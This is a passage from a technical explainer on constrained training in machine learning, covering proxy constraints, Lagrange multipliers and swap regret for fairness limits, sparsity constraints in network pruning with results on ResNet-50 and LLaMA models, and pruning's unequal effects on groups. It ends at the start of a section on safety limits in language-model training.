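| 0.8, −0.8, −1.4, −2.7 | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −3 | 75% | 41% | 83% |

Suppose the positive rate may be at most 50%. The scores in the top row already meet this limit, but their hinge average is far above it. If training lowers all four scores equally until the hinge average is 50%, the result is the second row, where the classifier selects only one applicant. The sigmoid can instead underestimate the rate. In the last row its average is 41%, which is within the limit, but the true rate is 75%.

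The hinge is even less suitable for limiting the gap between two groups in both directions. The gap p⁺(D₁) − p⁺(D₂) equals p⁺(D₁) + p⁻(D₂) − 1, and the hinge version replaces the two rates with averages of max(0, 1 + s) and max(0, 1 − s), which add up to at least 2 for any score s. The hinge versions of the two directions therefore add up to at least 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, so one of them is always 1 or more. With these hinge constraints, no model can satisfy a limit of 5 points on the gap, not even one that gives everybody the same score.

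Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, found a similar failure in a published method that bounds the gap from above and below. On their toy data, no classifier met the method's constraints when the allowed gap was 1.13 or less, although a true gap cannot exceed 1.

Zafar and colleagues in 2017 and Donini and colleagues in 2018 used the score itself as a linear stand-in, which amounts to comparing the groups' average scores. Lohaus and colleagues point out that this ignores the model's intercept, the constant added to every score. Suppose one group has scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1 and another has 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both averages are zero, and they stay equal if we add the same number to all eight scores. But a classifier that selects positive scores selects 50% of the first group and 25% of the second. If we subtract 2 from every score, it selects 0% and 25%, and if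 we instead add 1.5, it selects everyone. All three cases count as perfectly fair under the stand-in because the average scores are equal.

The linear proxy is especially weak with flexible models. Raising one person's score from 3 to 103 in a group of 100 raises the group's average by 1 and changes no decision. A flexible model can adjust a few people's scores this way without changing the rest. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 records from the Adult income data and varied the threshold on the linear constraint. With complex models, the threshold had no effect on the true gap.

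"Too Relaxed to Be Fair" proposes SearchFair, which adds a weighted convex proxy for the fairness gap to the loss, trains a model, measures its true gap and adjusts the weight. The paper proves that under fairly mild conditions the true gap changes continuously with the weight. If one weight produces a model that favours the first group and another produces one that favours the second, some weight in between makes the gap zero, and repeatedly halving the interval finds it. Each weight tried takes a training run, and the search handles only one gap between two groups.

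### The proxy-Lagrangian

A multiplier update needs only the value of a constraint, which the program can always compute by counting. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, therefore use the true rate to update the multipliers and a smooth stand-in, called a proxy constraint, only to update the parameters.

Let eᵢ(θ) be the true excess of constraint i over its threshold, and let ẽᵢ(θ) be the proxy's excess, which must never be smaller than the true one. Two functions replace the ordinary Lagrangian:

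ℒ_θ(θ, λ) = λ₀ L(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ ẽᵢ(θ)

ℒ_λ(θ, λ) = Σᵢ λᵢ eᵢ(θ)

The parameter updates decrease ℒ_θ, and the multiplier updates increase ℒ_λ. The loss now has its own weight, λ₀, and all the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The ratio λᵢ/λ₀ acts as an ordinary multiplier. When the model violates a constraint, weight moves from the loss to that constraint, and when every constraint has slack, weight moves back to the loss.

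For the four applicants in the top row of the table, the true excess over a 50% limit is zero, so the multiplier does not change. If both updates used the hinge, the excess would be 80 points and the multiplier would keep rising.

The algorithm stores the weights indirectly, in a square table M with one row and one column for the loss and for each constraint. Every column adds up to 1, and all entries start equal. Each round has four steps:

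1. Find the weights λ that M leaves unchanged, so that Mλ = λ.
2. Take a gradient step on θ that lowers ℒ_θ at those weights.
3. Measure the true excess of each constraint, with e₀ = 0 for the loss, and multiply the entry in row i and column j of M by exp(η_λ eᵢ λⱼ).
4. Rescale each column so that it adds up to 1 again.

The result is a randomised classifier that draws the model from round t with probability proportional to λ₀ in that round, so it rarely uses models from rounds in which most of the weight was on violated constraints.

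### Why the multipliers need swap regret

The table M is more complicated than a rule that adjusts the weights directly because it is designed to meet a stricter standard of success, low swap regret. Regret measures how much higher the total of ℒ_λ could have been in hindsight. Ordinary regret, also called external regret, compares the actual weights with the best fixed choice for all rounds. Swap regret compares them with the best rule of the form "whenever the weight was on j, put it on i instead".

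Two rounds with two constraints show the difference.

| Round | All weight on | Excess of constraint 1 | Excess of constraint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The loss | +10 points | −10 points |
| B | Constraint 2 | −10 points | +10 points |

The actual total of ℒ_λ is 0 + 10 = 10. Any fixed choice would have given 0, so there is no ordinary regret. But λ₀ is zero in round B, so the final classifier always uses the model from round A, which violates constraint 1 by 10 points. The problem does show up in swap regret, because putting the weight on constraint 1 whenever it was on the loss would have raised the total from 10 to 20.

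The gain from moving weight from the loss to constraint i is the violation of constraint i, weighted by λ₀. Low swap regret therefore means that the final mixture nearly meets every constraint. Low ordinary regret is enough when there is only one constraint, or for the ordinary Lagrangian, where both updates use the same function.

### What the guarantee covers

Let ε_θ be the average regret of the parameter choices, ε_λ the average swap regret of the weights and λ̄₀ the average weight on the loss. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan prove that for the final mixture

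expected loss ≤ (lowest loss of any model that meets every proxy) + (ε_θ + ε_λ)/λ̄₀

expected excess of each true constraint ≤ ε_λ/λ̄₀

Both regrets shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, and the bound on ε_λ grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of constraints. Dividing by λ̄₀ can make the bounds loose. Suppose the loss ranges over an interval of length 1, some model meets every proxy with a margin of 0.1, and both regrets are 0.01. The theorem then guarantees only λ̄₀ ≥ 0.073, which allows a violation of about 14 percentage points.

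The bound on the loss compares the mixture with the best model that meets the proxy constraints, although better models may meet the true constraints. In theory, then, the method is no better than enforcing the proxies in both updates. Cotter and colleagues expect it to do better in practice because more models meet the true constraints than the proxies, so training can choose from a larger set. When a constraint limits a gap in both directions to less than 100 percentage points, no model meets the hinge proxies, so the bound has no model to compare the mixture with.

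The theorem holds only if the parameter steps also have low regret. Gradient steps achieve this if the loss and the proxies are convex, even though the true rates are not. For non-convex problems, the theorem is proved for a solver that always comes close to the lowest possible value of ℒ_θ. No such solver exists for deep networks, so there is no guarantee when they are trained by gradient steps.

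### When no single model is stable

The output is a mixture because a non-convex problem may have no single model at which training can settle. In the earlier example of minimising −w² subject to w ≤ 1, the Lagrangian is lowest at either w = 0 or w = 3, depending on the multiplier λ. At w = 0 the constraint has slack, so λ falls until w = 3 becomes better. Moving to w = 3 violates the constraint, so λ rises until w = 0 is better again. No pair of w and λ is stable, so the game between them has no pure Nash equilibrium.

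A mixture can be stable. At λ = 3 the two ends tie, and choosing w = 3 a third of the time and w = 0 otherwise gives an average w of 1. The average loss is −3, compared with −1 for the best single feasible choice. But the mixture meets the constraint only on average. That is acceptable for a limit on a rate, which is itself an average over cases, but not for a phone's memory limit, which the model would exceed a third of the time.

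Cotter and colleagues saw signs of this instability when they trained a small network on the COMPAS reoffending data. Its error and constraint violations oscillated throughout training. With hinge constraints in both updates, the last model violated the constraints on the training data by 12.8 points, more than the 11.5 points for a model trained without constraints.

### Shrinking the mixture

A mixture of every model from a long training run would be impractical to store. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan shrink it with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. The program measures the loss and the true excesses of T saved models and then chooses their probabilities pₜ:

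minimise Σₜ pₜ L(θₜ) subject to Σₜ pₜ eᵢ(θₜ) ≤ ε for every constraint i

The probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, and ε is the smallest tolerance, zero if possible, for which a solution exists.

A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region. With T unknowns, a corner is a point where at least T independent conditions hold with equality. One of them is that the probabilities add up to 1, and at most m others are constraints on the excesses. At least T − m − 1 must therefore have the form pₜ = 0, so at most m + 1 models have positive probability. With one constraint, two models are enough, as in the earlier coin flip between models A and B.

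The linear program's solution is at least as good as the original mixture on the data used to solve it, because that mixture is one of the options. The program often removes poor models produced early in training.

### The Adult experiment

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan tested the method on the Adult income data. They trained linear models on 120 yes-or-no features and imposed a version of equal opportunity. Among people who earned more than $50,000 a year, the positive rate for each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. They saved 100 models in each constrained run, and the linear program reduced these to three. The table gives each group's rate on new data as a percentage of the overall rate.

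| Training | Test error | Women | Men | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Hinge in both updates | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Proxy method | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

The hinge constraints overshot, raising the rate for Black people well above the overall rate and lowering accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The proxy method met all four limits on the training data and matched the error of unconstrained training. On the test data, it missed two limits by less than one point. The hinge constraints' overshoot helped here, because it left enough slack to absorb the difference between training and test data.

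This result did not hold up when Cotter and colleagues repeated the test in the longer paper with a different split of the data. Test error was 14.4% for the hinge method and 14.3% for both the proxy method and unconstrained training. The hinge method's largest constraint violation was only 0.3 points, while the proxy method's was 5.6 points, the same as for unconstrained training. The constraint for Black people used only 345 positive training examples and 179 positive test examples, so chance may explain much of the difference between the two experiments.

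Another possible reason for such failures is that a true rate depends only on which side of zero each score falls. Training can meet a limit by moving some scores from just below zero to just above it, which hardly changes the loss, and a small change in the data can then reverse those decisions. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) reports that models that met limits on the true rates had many scores close to zero and performed poorly on new data. The older convex proxies also depend on the distance from zero, but in one comparison, using such a proxy gave a solution close to the trivial model that gives everyone a score of zero.

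### Limits on recall and churn

Recall is another name for the true-positive rate. Churn is the share of cases in which a new model's decision differs from that of the model it replaces. High churn can confuse users and disrupt other systems that rely on the decisions. If h is the old model, churn on D is

(new "yes" where h gave "no" + new "no" where h gave "yes") / (number of cases in D)

The old model's decisions are fixed, so both counts are over fixed sets of cases and churn can be written as a rate constraint. Measuring churn requires no labels, but a variant called loss-only churn does require them, because it counts only cases that the old model classified correctly.

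In the longer paper, Cotter and colleagues tested both kinds of limit on problems from Google. The recall task was to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same business. A small neural network had to reach 95% recall in each of 16 countries, on chains and on non-chains. Its accuracy on non-chains could be at most 10 points lower than on chains. The churn task was to discard irrelevant search results. In each of ten regions, the new model could get wrong at most 5% of the cases the old model got right. The constrained results are for mixtures that the linear program had shrunk.

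| Result on new data | Unconstrained | Hinge in both updates | Proxy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall task: error | 15.2% | 25.4% | 19.8% |
| Recall task: worst violation | 23.6 points | 2.8 points | 9.0 points |
| Churn task: error | 27.6% | 33.7% | 32.4% |
| Churn task: worst violation | 32.3 points | None | 1.3 points |

The old search model had an error of 39.7%, so every new model was a clear improvement overall, but without the constraint there were heavy losses in at least one region. The proxy method met the limits for both tasks on the training data. On new data, it missed them by a wide margin for the recall task, which had only 11,560 training examples spread over many countries. The gap was much smaller for the churn task, which had almost 1.3 million examples.

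On new data, the proxy method has lower error than the hinge but larger violations, so these figures do not show that it is better. Cotter and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive, but they advise against using the hinge in both updates because this usually gave worse results in their tests and is hardly any simpler. They also recommend setting stricter limits than necessary, to allow for differences between training and new data. A follow-up method uses a separate data set for the multipliers.

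The proxy method did better in an independent test by Lohaus and colleagues, who compared five ways of training fair classifiers, including unconstrained training, on six data sets with the allowed fairness gap set to zero. Only SearchFair and the proxy method reliably came close to that target. On the Adult data, however, the methods that achieved demographic parity did so by giving almost everyone the same prediction.

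### Simpler versions

The swap-regret update, which uses the table M, may be unnecessary in practice. Cotter and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient ascent on the multipliers, still with the true rates. This simpler update has no guarantee, but across seven data sets they found little reason to prefer the swap-regret one. The exception was a task of deciding whether a search query called for a map, where the swap-regret update had a test error of 30.0% and a worst violation of 1.8 points, compared with 31.0% and 2.3 points for the simpler one.

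A single model also often did as well as the mixture. To choose it, Cotter and colleagues ranked the saved models by loss and by worst violation, took the worse of each model's two ranks, and picked the model for which that rank was best. On the recall task with the simpler update, this model had an error of 20.5% and the mixture 20.6%, and the worst violation was 7.5 points for both. Taking the last model is riskier, because training may stop at a bad point in an oscillation. Many developers can therefore make a small change to gradient descent-ascent, using the true rate in the multiplier update and saving good models during training.

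### Very many constraints

Using one multiplier per constraint becomes impractical when there are thousands of constraints. A search engine, for instance, might have a fairness limit for every query. If each query appears only once in training, each multiplier gets a single update and has almost no effect.

In *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (2020), Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues proposed computing the multipliers with a second model. This model takes a description of a constraint, such as the features of a query, and outputs the multiplier. A violation on one query therefore also raises the multipliers for similar queries. In the simplest case, where a set of constraints shares one multiplier, the method enforces only their average. A more flexible multiplier model can enforce finer distinctions.

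They tested this on data about crime in 1,994 US communities. They required the classifier's error rate on each of 535 overlapping groups, defined by the communities' racial composition, to be at most one percentage point above the overall rate. With a multiplier network of three hidden layers, at least 95% of the groups met the limit on the training data. On new data, the 95th-percentile violation was 5 points, compared with 9 for unconstrained training. The overall error rose from 15% to 21%, a large increase for a modest gain. A linear multiplier model kept the error at 15% but had a violation of 14 points.

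For ranking search results, the limit applied separately to each query and covered errors in comparing documents from two groups. The 90th-percentile violation on new queries fell from 28 to 20 points, while overall error rose from 39.4% to 41.2%. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee every constraint holds.

### Removing the randomness

Random decisions can give the same applicant different answers. They also make a system harder to test and debug, and they reward persistence. If a spam filter lets a particular message through 1% of the time, a sender who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting it through.

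Taking a majority vote of the classifiers in a mixture removes the randomness but can violate the constraint. If a mixture selects each of 100 applicants with a probability of 30%, it selects about 30 of them, but a majority vote selects none.

*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) proves limits on how closely a deterministic classifier can imitate a random one, and compares several ways to do so. One is hashing, which turns each applicant's data into a fixed number between 0 and 1 that looks random. If the classifier selects everyone whose number is below 0.3, it again selects about 30 of the 100, and the same data always produce the same answer. This works only if the applicants' data differ enough. If all 100 had identical records, the classifier would select all of them or none.

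With hashing, a trivial change to an application can also reverse the decision, and two nearly identical people can get different decisions. Another approach sorts cases into bins. According to a review that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, the deterministic classifiers performed close to the random one and better than a simple cut-off. More bins improved the group fairness measures but made the decisions less orderly.

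A single trained model can also be arbitrary. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that predictions for some people vary so much between separately trained models that the decision is effectively arbitrary. A deterministic classifier gives these people the same answer every time they apply, but another training run might have produced the opposite answer.

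## Sparsity as a limit on the number of weights

A limit on density, the share of a network's weights that are not zero, depends only on the weights, whereas the constraints in the last two sections depend on the model's predictions. Researchers often report sparsity instead, the share of weights that are zero, so a network with 90% sparsity has a density of 10%.

Such limits usually come from hardware. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, pruned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, and ran it on a consumer graphics card. (To prune a network is to remove weights by setting them to zero.)

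| Sparsity | Memory (MB) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13,596 | 54 |
| 50% | 8,870 | 73 |
| 70% | 5,603 | 105 |
| 90% | 2,918 | 139 |
| 95% | 1,743 | 217 |

On a device with 6,000 MB free, the version with 70% sparsity fits, but the one with 50% does not. If memory is the only concern, shrinking the model further brings no benefit, so a threshold describes the requirement better than a penalty. Memory use falls more slowly than density because a sparse format must also store the positions of the remaining weights.

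Reaching these speeds requires special software because the zeros are scattered through the network. Structured pruning instead removes whole units, such as neurons, image channels or attention heads (parallel components of a language model's layers). This leaves a smaller ordinary network that runs on standard software, but the developer has less choice about what to remove.

### Random gates

Like a selection rate, a count of non-zero weights has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. For example, moving a weight from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count unchanged. The count falls only when a weight reaches exactly zero, which almost never happens with ordinary gradient steps. Trying every pattern of zeros is also infeasible, since there are about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 weights out of 100.

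Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, multiply each weight by a random gate z between 0 and 1. At every training step the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each gate and computes

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

Training adjusts log α, which makes the gate more or less likely to be open. The other settings are fixed, for example at β = 0.5, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1. The second line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then cuts off both ends, so the gate is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. This is the hard-concrete distribution. The chance that a gate is not zero has a simple formula:

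P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))

The table applies both formulas to four gates.

| log α | z if u = 0.2 | z if u = 0.5 | z if u = 0.8 | Chance of being non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 96.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 76.8% |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 31.0% |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.7% |

The expected density is the average of the last column, 52.4%. Unlike the count, it changes smoothly with log α. Lowering the third gate's log α from −2 to −3 reduces its chance of being open to 14.2% and the expected density to 48.2%, which would meet a limit of 50%.

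The finished model needs fixed gates, and its density can differ from the expected density. If each gate takes its median value (the u = 0.5 column), two of the four gates are open and the density is 50%. Louizos and colleagues used a slightly different rule, under which the third gate would have a value of 0.04 and stay open, making the density 75%. The difference shrinks as training pushes each gate towards being almost always open or almost always closed.

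### The density constraint of 2022

Louizos and colleagues added the expected count to the loss with a fixed penalty. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, turned it into a constraint:

(expected number of open gates) / (number of gates) ≤ ε

The limit can cover the whole network or each layer separately. In most of Gallego-Posada and colleagues' experiments, one gate controlled a whole neuron or channel. On larger networks, the fixed penalty was even harder to tune than in the seven-run search described earlier. When they trained an 18-layer image classifier, its density stayed above 80% while the penalty weight rose by several orders of magnitude, and then the density suddenly dropped below 40%.

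They trained the constrained version with ordinary multiplier updates plus resets, which return a multiplier to zero as soon as the network meets its constraint. Without resets, a small digit-recognition network with a density limit of 30% overshot to well below that limit.

In the min-max form of the problem, the best multiplier for any model with slack is zero. A reset sets the multiplier to zero immediately, whereas gradient ascent would approach zero slowly. However, networks trained with resets tend to finish slightly too dense, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Sohrabi and colleagues.

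The largest test used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Gallego-Posada and colleagues compared their method with magnitude pruning, which removes the channels with the smallest weights from a trained network and then trains the rest further. The dense network had an error of 23.90%, and the table gives the errors of the pruned networks.

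| Density limit | One constraint on the whole network | One constraint per layer | Magnitude pruning per layer, 20 more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24.68% | 24.97% | 24.68% |
| 70% | 25.53% | 26.98% | 26.14% |
| 50% | 27.51% | 27.89% | 29.16% |
| 30% | 29.65% | 31.71% | 34.74% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, since both methods remove the same share of weights from every layer. Magnitude pruning did better at the two mild limits, while the layer constraints did better at the two strict ones. Magnitude pruning was still improving when the extra training ended, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. A single constraint on the whole network gave the lowest errors of the constrained runs, but at the 50% limit it needed 58% of the dense network's computation, compared with 38% for separate layer constraints.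 A developer who needs the network to run at a certain speed would therefore need to constrain computation directly.

Every constrained network in the table exceeded its limit by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The method's success with 48 layer constraints at once is more impressive, because tuning 48 penalty weights by trial and error would be impractical.

*Advancing Weight and Channel Sparsification with Enhanced Saliency* (2025) has since reported a better result for ResNet-50, a version with 80% sparsity that was one percentage point more accurate than the dense network. The result is only loosely comparable with those from 2022, because the method removed individual weights, which is easier than removing channels, and trained for 500 epochs instead of the usual 100. It still shows that ResNet-50 can reach 80% sparsity without losing accuracy on this task.

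### Keeping the k largest weights

A limit on the number of non-zero weights is one of the few requirements in deep learning with an exact projection that is quick to compute. The projection finds the nearest set of weights with at most k non-zero values by keeping the k largest in absolute value and setting the rest to zero. With k = 2, the weights (0.9, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1) become (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0). Iterative hard thresholding, a classical method, repeats this after every gradient step, so the limit holds exactly throughout training without a multiplier or a random gate.

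The simplest version tends to keep whichever weights it kept first. Suppose the next gradient step raises the third weight from 0 to 0.01. That is smaller than 0.5 in absolute value, so the projection sets it back to zero, and this repeats at every step. A weight's size is also a poor guide to its importance. A weight of 0.1 on an input of typical size 100 affects the output far more than a weight of 0.9 on an input of size 1.

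Recent methods keep the exact limit but let removed parts return. *GRASPrune* (2026) stores a score for each removable unit of a language model and, at every step, uses the scores to choose a set of units within the limit. The network runs with that set, but the gradients pass through a smooth version of the choice, so a removed unit's score can rise again. Units can count by different amounts toward the limit, which suits a limit on memory. *LaPrune* (2026) uses a soft mask whose entries always add up to k. For four weights and k = 2, the mask can move gradually from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1, 0, 0) while the total stays at 2.

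### The L1 norm

An older approach limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights, the L1 norm, instead of the number of non-zero weights. This limit is convex and produces exact zeros. For example, minimising the loss (w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 1)² subject to |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 2 gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, with a loss of 2. Allowing only one non-zero weight instead gives w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0, with a loss of 1. Both limits remove w₂, but the L1 limit also shrinks w₁, which raises the loss.

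The threshold on the L1 norm also does not determine how many weights are nonzero. Raising it from 2 to 3 in this example gives w₁ = 2.5 and w₂ = 0.5, so neither weight is zero. A developer who needs a particular density must search for the threshold that produces it, much as with a fixed penalty.

L1 is still the natural choice for convex models such as linear regression, where training reliably finds the best solution and the exact number of weights seldom matters. It can work for neural networks too. *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026) trained image classifiers with an L1 term. At every sparsity tested, their accuracy was comparable to or better than that of a dense network that had been pruned and retrained.

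If the only requirement is a limit on the number of weights, projection is usually the better choice because it meets the limit exactly. Multipliers are useful when a requirement has no easy projection, or when the developer wants to combine it with others, such as a limit on the gap between groups.

### Pruning a language model to a target shape

Training a small language model from scratch is expensive, so developers often cut down a larger one. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, pruned LLaMA-2-7B to 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. They fixed the exact shape of the smaller model in advance, copying it from existing models of that size, because irregular shapes run slowly. Hard-concrete gates covered layers, attention heads and the widths of the layers. For a target of H heads in a layer, the training objective included

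λ (Σz − H) + φ (Σz − H)²

This has the form of an augmented Lagrangian for an equality constraint, except that training raises φ as well as adjusting λ. The derivative with respect to φ is a square, so it is never negative, and φ can only grow until the layer has the right number of heads.

This stage was about five times slower than ordinary training, so Xia and colleagues ran it on only 0.4 billion tokens. They then trained the pruned model normally on another 50 billion. The resulting 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on 11 benchmarks. OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, a model of similar size trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, averaged 55.7%, and the original LLaMA-2-7B averaged 64.6%. Xia and colleagues put the computation at 3% of what training from scratch would need. That figure excludes the two trillion tokens already used to train LLaMA-2-7B, so the saving applies only to developers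 who can start from a model that someone else has trained.

The same pair of terms appears in *Cache Me If You Can* (2025), which prunes the memory a language model uses to keep track of a long text. Its target sparsity starts at zero and rises over more than half of the training steps to avoid a large, sudden violation of the constraint.

### Replacing the random gates

By 2026 the random gates had become the weak part of this approach. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the augmented Lagrangian but removes the randomness. The network multiplies each unit's output by an adjustable number z, or by zero if z is negative. The constraint sums a score for each unit that rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 2μ, and training gradually lowers μ. A unit with z = 0.4 counts as 0.36 of a unit when μ is 0.5 and as a whole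 unit once μ is 0.2 or less, so the sum approaches the number of units kept.

Huang and colleagues tested the changes one at a time on LLaMA-7B, an older model, with 20% of its units removed. The figures are average accuracy on a set of standard tasks.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense model | 65.96% |
| Hard-concrete gates | 59.95% |
| Gates without randomness | 61.74% |
| Gates that can also exceed 1 | 63.92% |
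| Also trained to imitate the dense model | 64.13% |

The hard-concrete version lost six percentage points and the final version lost less than two. On DeepSeekMoE-16B, which splits computation among many small subnetworks, the two versions differed by only 0.3 points, so the final version's advantage depends on the model. All these runs kept the original weights frozen, which may put hard-concrete gates at a greater disadvantage than in Sheared LLaMA, where the weights could adapt.

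The method takes little computation because the weights are frozen. A run on LLaMA-7B took about 40 minutes on four graphics processors. Removing half the units made the model 2.2 times as fast on a consumer graphics card but reduced its accuracy to 56.07%. The accuracy of a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, fell from 71.08% to 70.04% with 20% of its units removed and to 63.35% with 60% removed. Huang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the method ends with exactly the required number of units. In their experiments, it came within one percentage point of that target.

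### Removing nine weights in ten

Removing single weights allows much higher sparsity. Lee and colleagues reach it with ELSA, which combines projection with multipliers. The program keeps two copies of the weights, a dense copy x that it trains and a sparse copy z, and imposes the constraint x = z. A third set of numbers, u, accumulates the difference between them, as a multiplier does. Each round has three steps:

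1. Train x on the loss plus a quadratic term that pulls it towards z − u.
2. Set z to the projection of x + u, keeping only k weights.
3. Add x − z to u.

This method, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), lets removed weights return. Suppose x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.4), u starts at zero and k = 2. The projection gives z = (0.9, 0.5, 0), and u becomes (0, 0, 0.4). Suppose that in the next round the loss keeps the third weight at 0.3 despite the pull towards −0.4, and the other weights do not change. Then x + u = (0.9, 0.5, 0.7), so the projection keeps the third weight and drops the second. ELSA also ranks the weights by their estimated effect on the loss, not by size alone.

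*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents ETAPS, a newer method that uses no multipliers. It lowers the number of allowed weights in 32 stages. Each stage removes the weights with the lowest product of size and average gradient, then trains a small subset of those that remain. For a target of 90% sparsity, the first stage removes about 8% of the weights, and 79% are gone halfway through. The last stages remove very few, which gives the network time to recover.

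The table compares the two on LLaMA-2-7B. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven tasks.

| Sparsity | Perplexity, ELSA | Perplexity, ETAPS | Accuracy, ELSA | Accuracy, ETAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 5.47 | 60.21% | 60.21% |
| 70% | 12.42 | 10.99 | 46.73% | 49.19% |
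| 80% | 17.99 | 14.17 | 41.77% | 44.50% |
| 90% | 27.98 | 20.98 | 38.41% | 38.84% |

ETAPS had lower perplexity than ELSA on all six models tested, at every sparsity from 50% to 90%. To prune LLaMA-2-7B to 90% sparsity, ETAPS needed one GPU instead of ELSA's four, and about half the total GPU time. So when the only constraint is a limit on the number of weights, gradually tightening that limit currently works better than using multipliers.

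ELSA and ETAPS perform far better than simpler methods, some of which have perplexities in the thousands at 90% sparsity. But the accuracy figures do not support Lee and colleagues' description of their models as retaining high fidelity. Plain magnitude pruning at 90% produces a useless model, with a perplexity of about 48,000, that still scores 32.84% because some guesses are correct. ELSA and ETAPS keep only about a fifth of the dense model's advantage over that score. A developer who needs a model that small might do better to train a small dense one.

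### Unequal damage

Pruning affects some of what a model has learned more than the rest. Xia and colleagues found that their pruned model kept more of its ability on computer code than on general web text, and they adjusted the mix of training data to compensate. Pruning can also affect some groups of people more than others, and average accuracy may hide this. On the CelebA hair-colour task, *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) found that average accuracy hardly changed until its method had removed about 70% of the weights, while accuracy on the worst group varied much more. Pruning does not always harm that group. The method, which searches for a part of the network that relies less on misleading cues, worked best for the worst group with 40% to 50% of the weights removed.

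Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, limit the damage directly. For each group g they compute

excess gap = (accuracy lost by group g) − (accuracy lost overall)

and require it to be at most ε. Suppose pruning lowers overall accuracy from 90% to 87% and one group's accuracy from 85% to 77%. The group has lost eight points and the whole data set three, so its excess gap is five points. With ε at two points, the group could lose at most five.

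The constraint applies only to the change in accuracy that pruning causes, so if the dense model was already less accurate for a group, the pruned model may be too. Training could also meet the limit by reducing accuracy for other groups, since that increases the overall loss of accuracy, although the main objective discourages this.

Hashemizadeh and colleagues enforce the limit with proxy constraints, using gaps in average loss as smooth stand-ins for the accuracy gaps. With 100 groups, a mini-batch of 128 examples contains about one from each, so a group's measured accuracy is often 0% or 100%. They therefore store the most recent results for each group and compute the accuracy from those.

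The researchers first removed the smallest weights in stages, then trained the remaining weights under the constraints. The next table gives the largest excess gap of any group, in percentage points. UTKFace and FairFace are collections of face photographs, and the model predicted the race of the person in each photograph. The groups were combinations of race and gender for UTKFace, races for FairFace and the 100 image classes for CIFAR-100.

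| Data set and sparsity | Limit | Ordinary training: training data | Ordinary training: test data | With constraints: training data | With constraints: test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, 90% | 3 | 10.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| UTKFace, 92.5% | 3 | 30.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| FairFace, 99% | 2 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 92.5% | 2 | 3.0 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 13.8 |

The constrained models met every limit on the training data. Their training accuracy fell by up to about two percentage points on UTKFace and by almost nothing elsewhere, and their test accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. But Hashemizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that no method they tried, including their own, reduced the unequal effects of pruning on unseen data.

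On UTKFace, by contrast, results on the training data overstated how unevenly pruning affected the groups. With ordinary training at 92.5% sparsity, one group lost 30.7 points more than average on the training images but at most 3.6 more on new ones. The dense model had probably memorised that group's training images without learning to recognise new members well, so it had little real ability to lose when pruned.

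On CIFAR-100, both pruned networks classified over 99% of the training images correctly but only about 65% of the test images, so the constraint had almost no training errors to redistribute. Some of the 13.8-point gap may also be noise, because each class has only 100 test images and the table reports the worst of 100 classes.

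## Safety limits in training language models

A classifier learns from inputs with correct labels, but most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. Developers therefore let the model generate answers, give each one a reward score, and train the model to raise the average reward. This average replaces the average loss on labelled data as the objective, and the safety requirement becomes a limit on the average cost of the generated answers. Thresholds and multipliers work as before.

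### Reward, cost and a reference model

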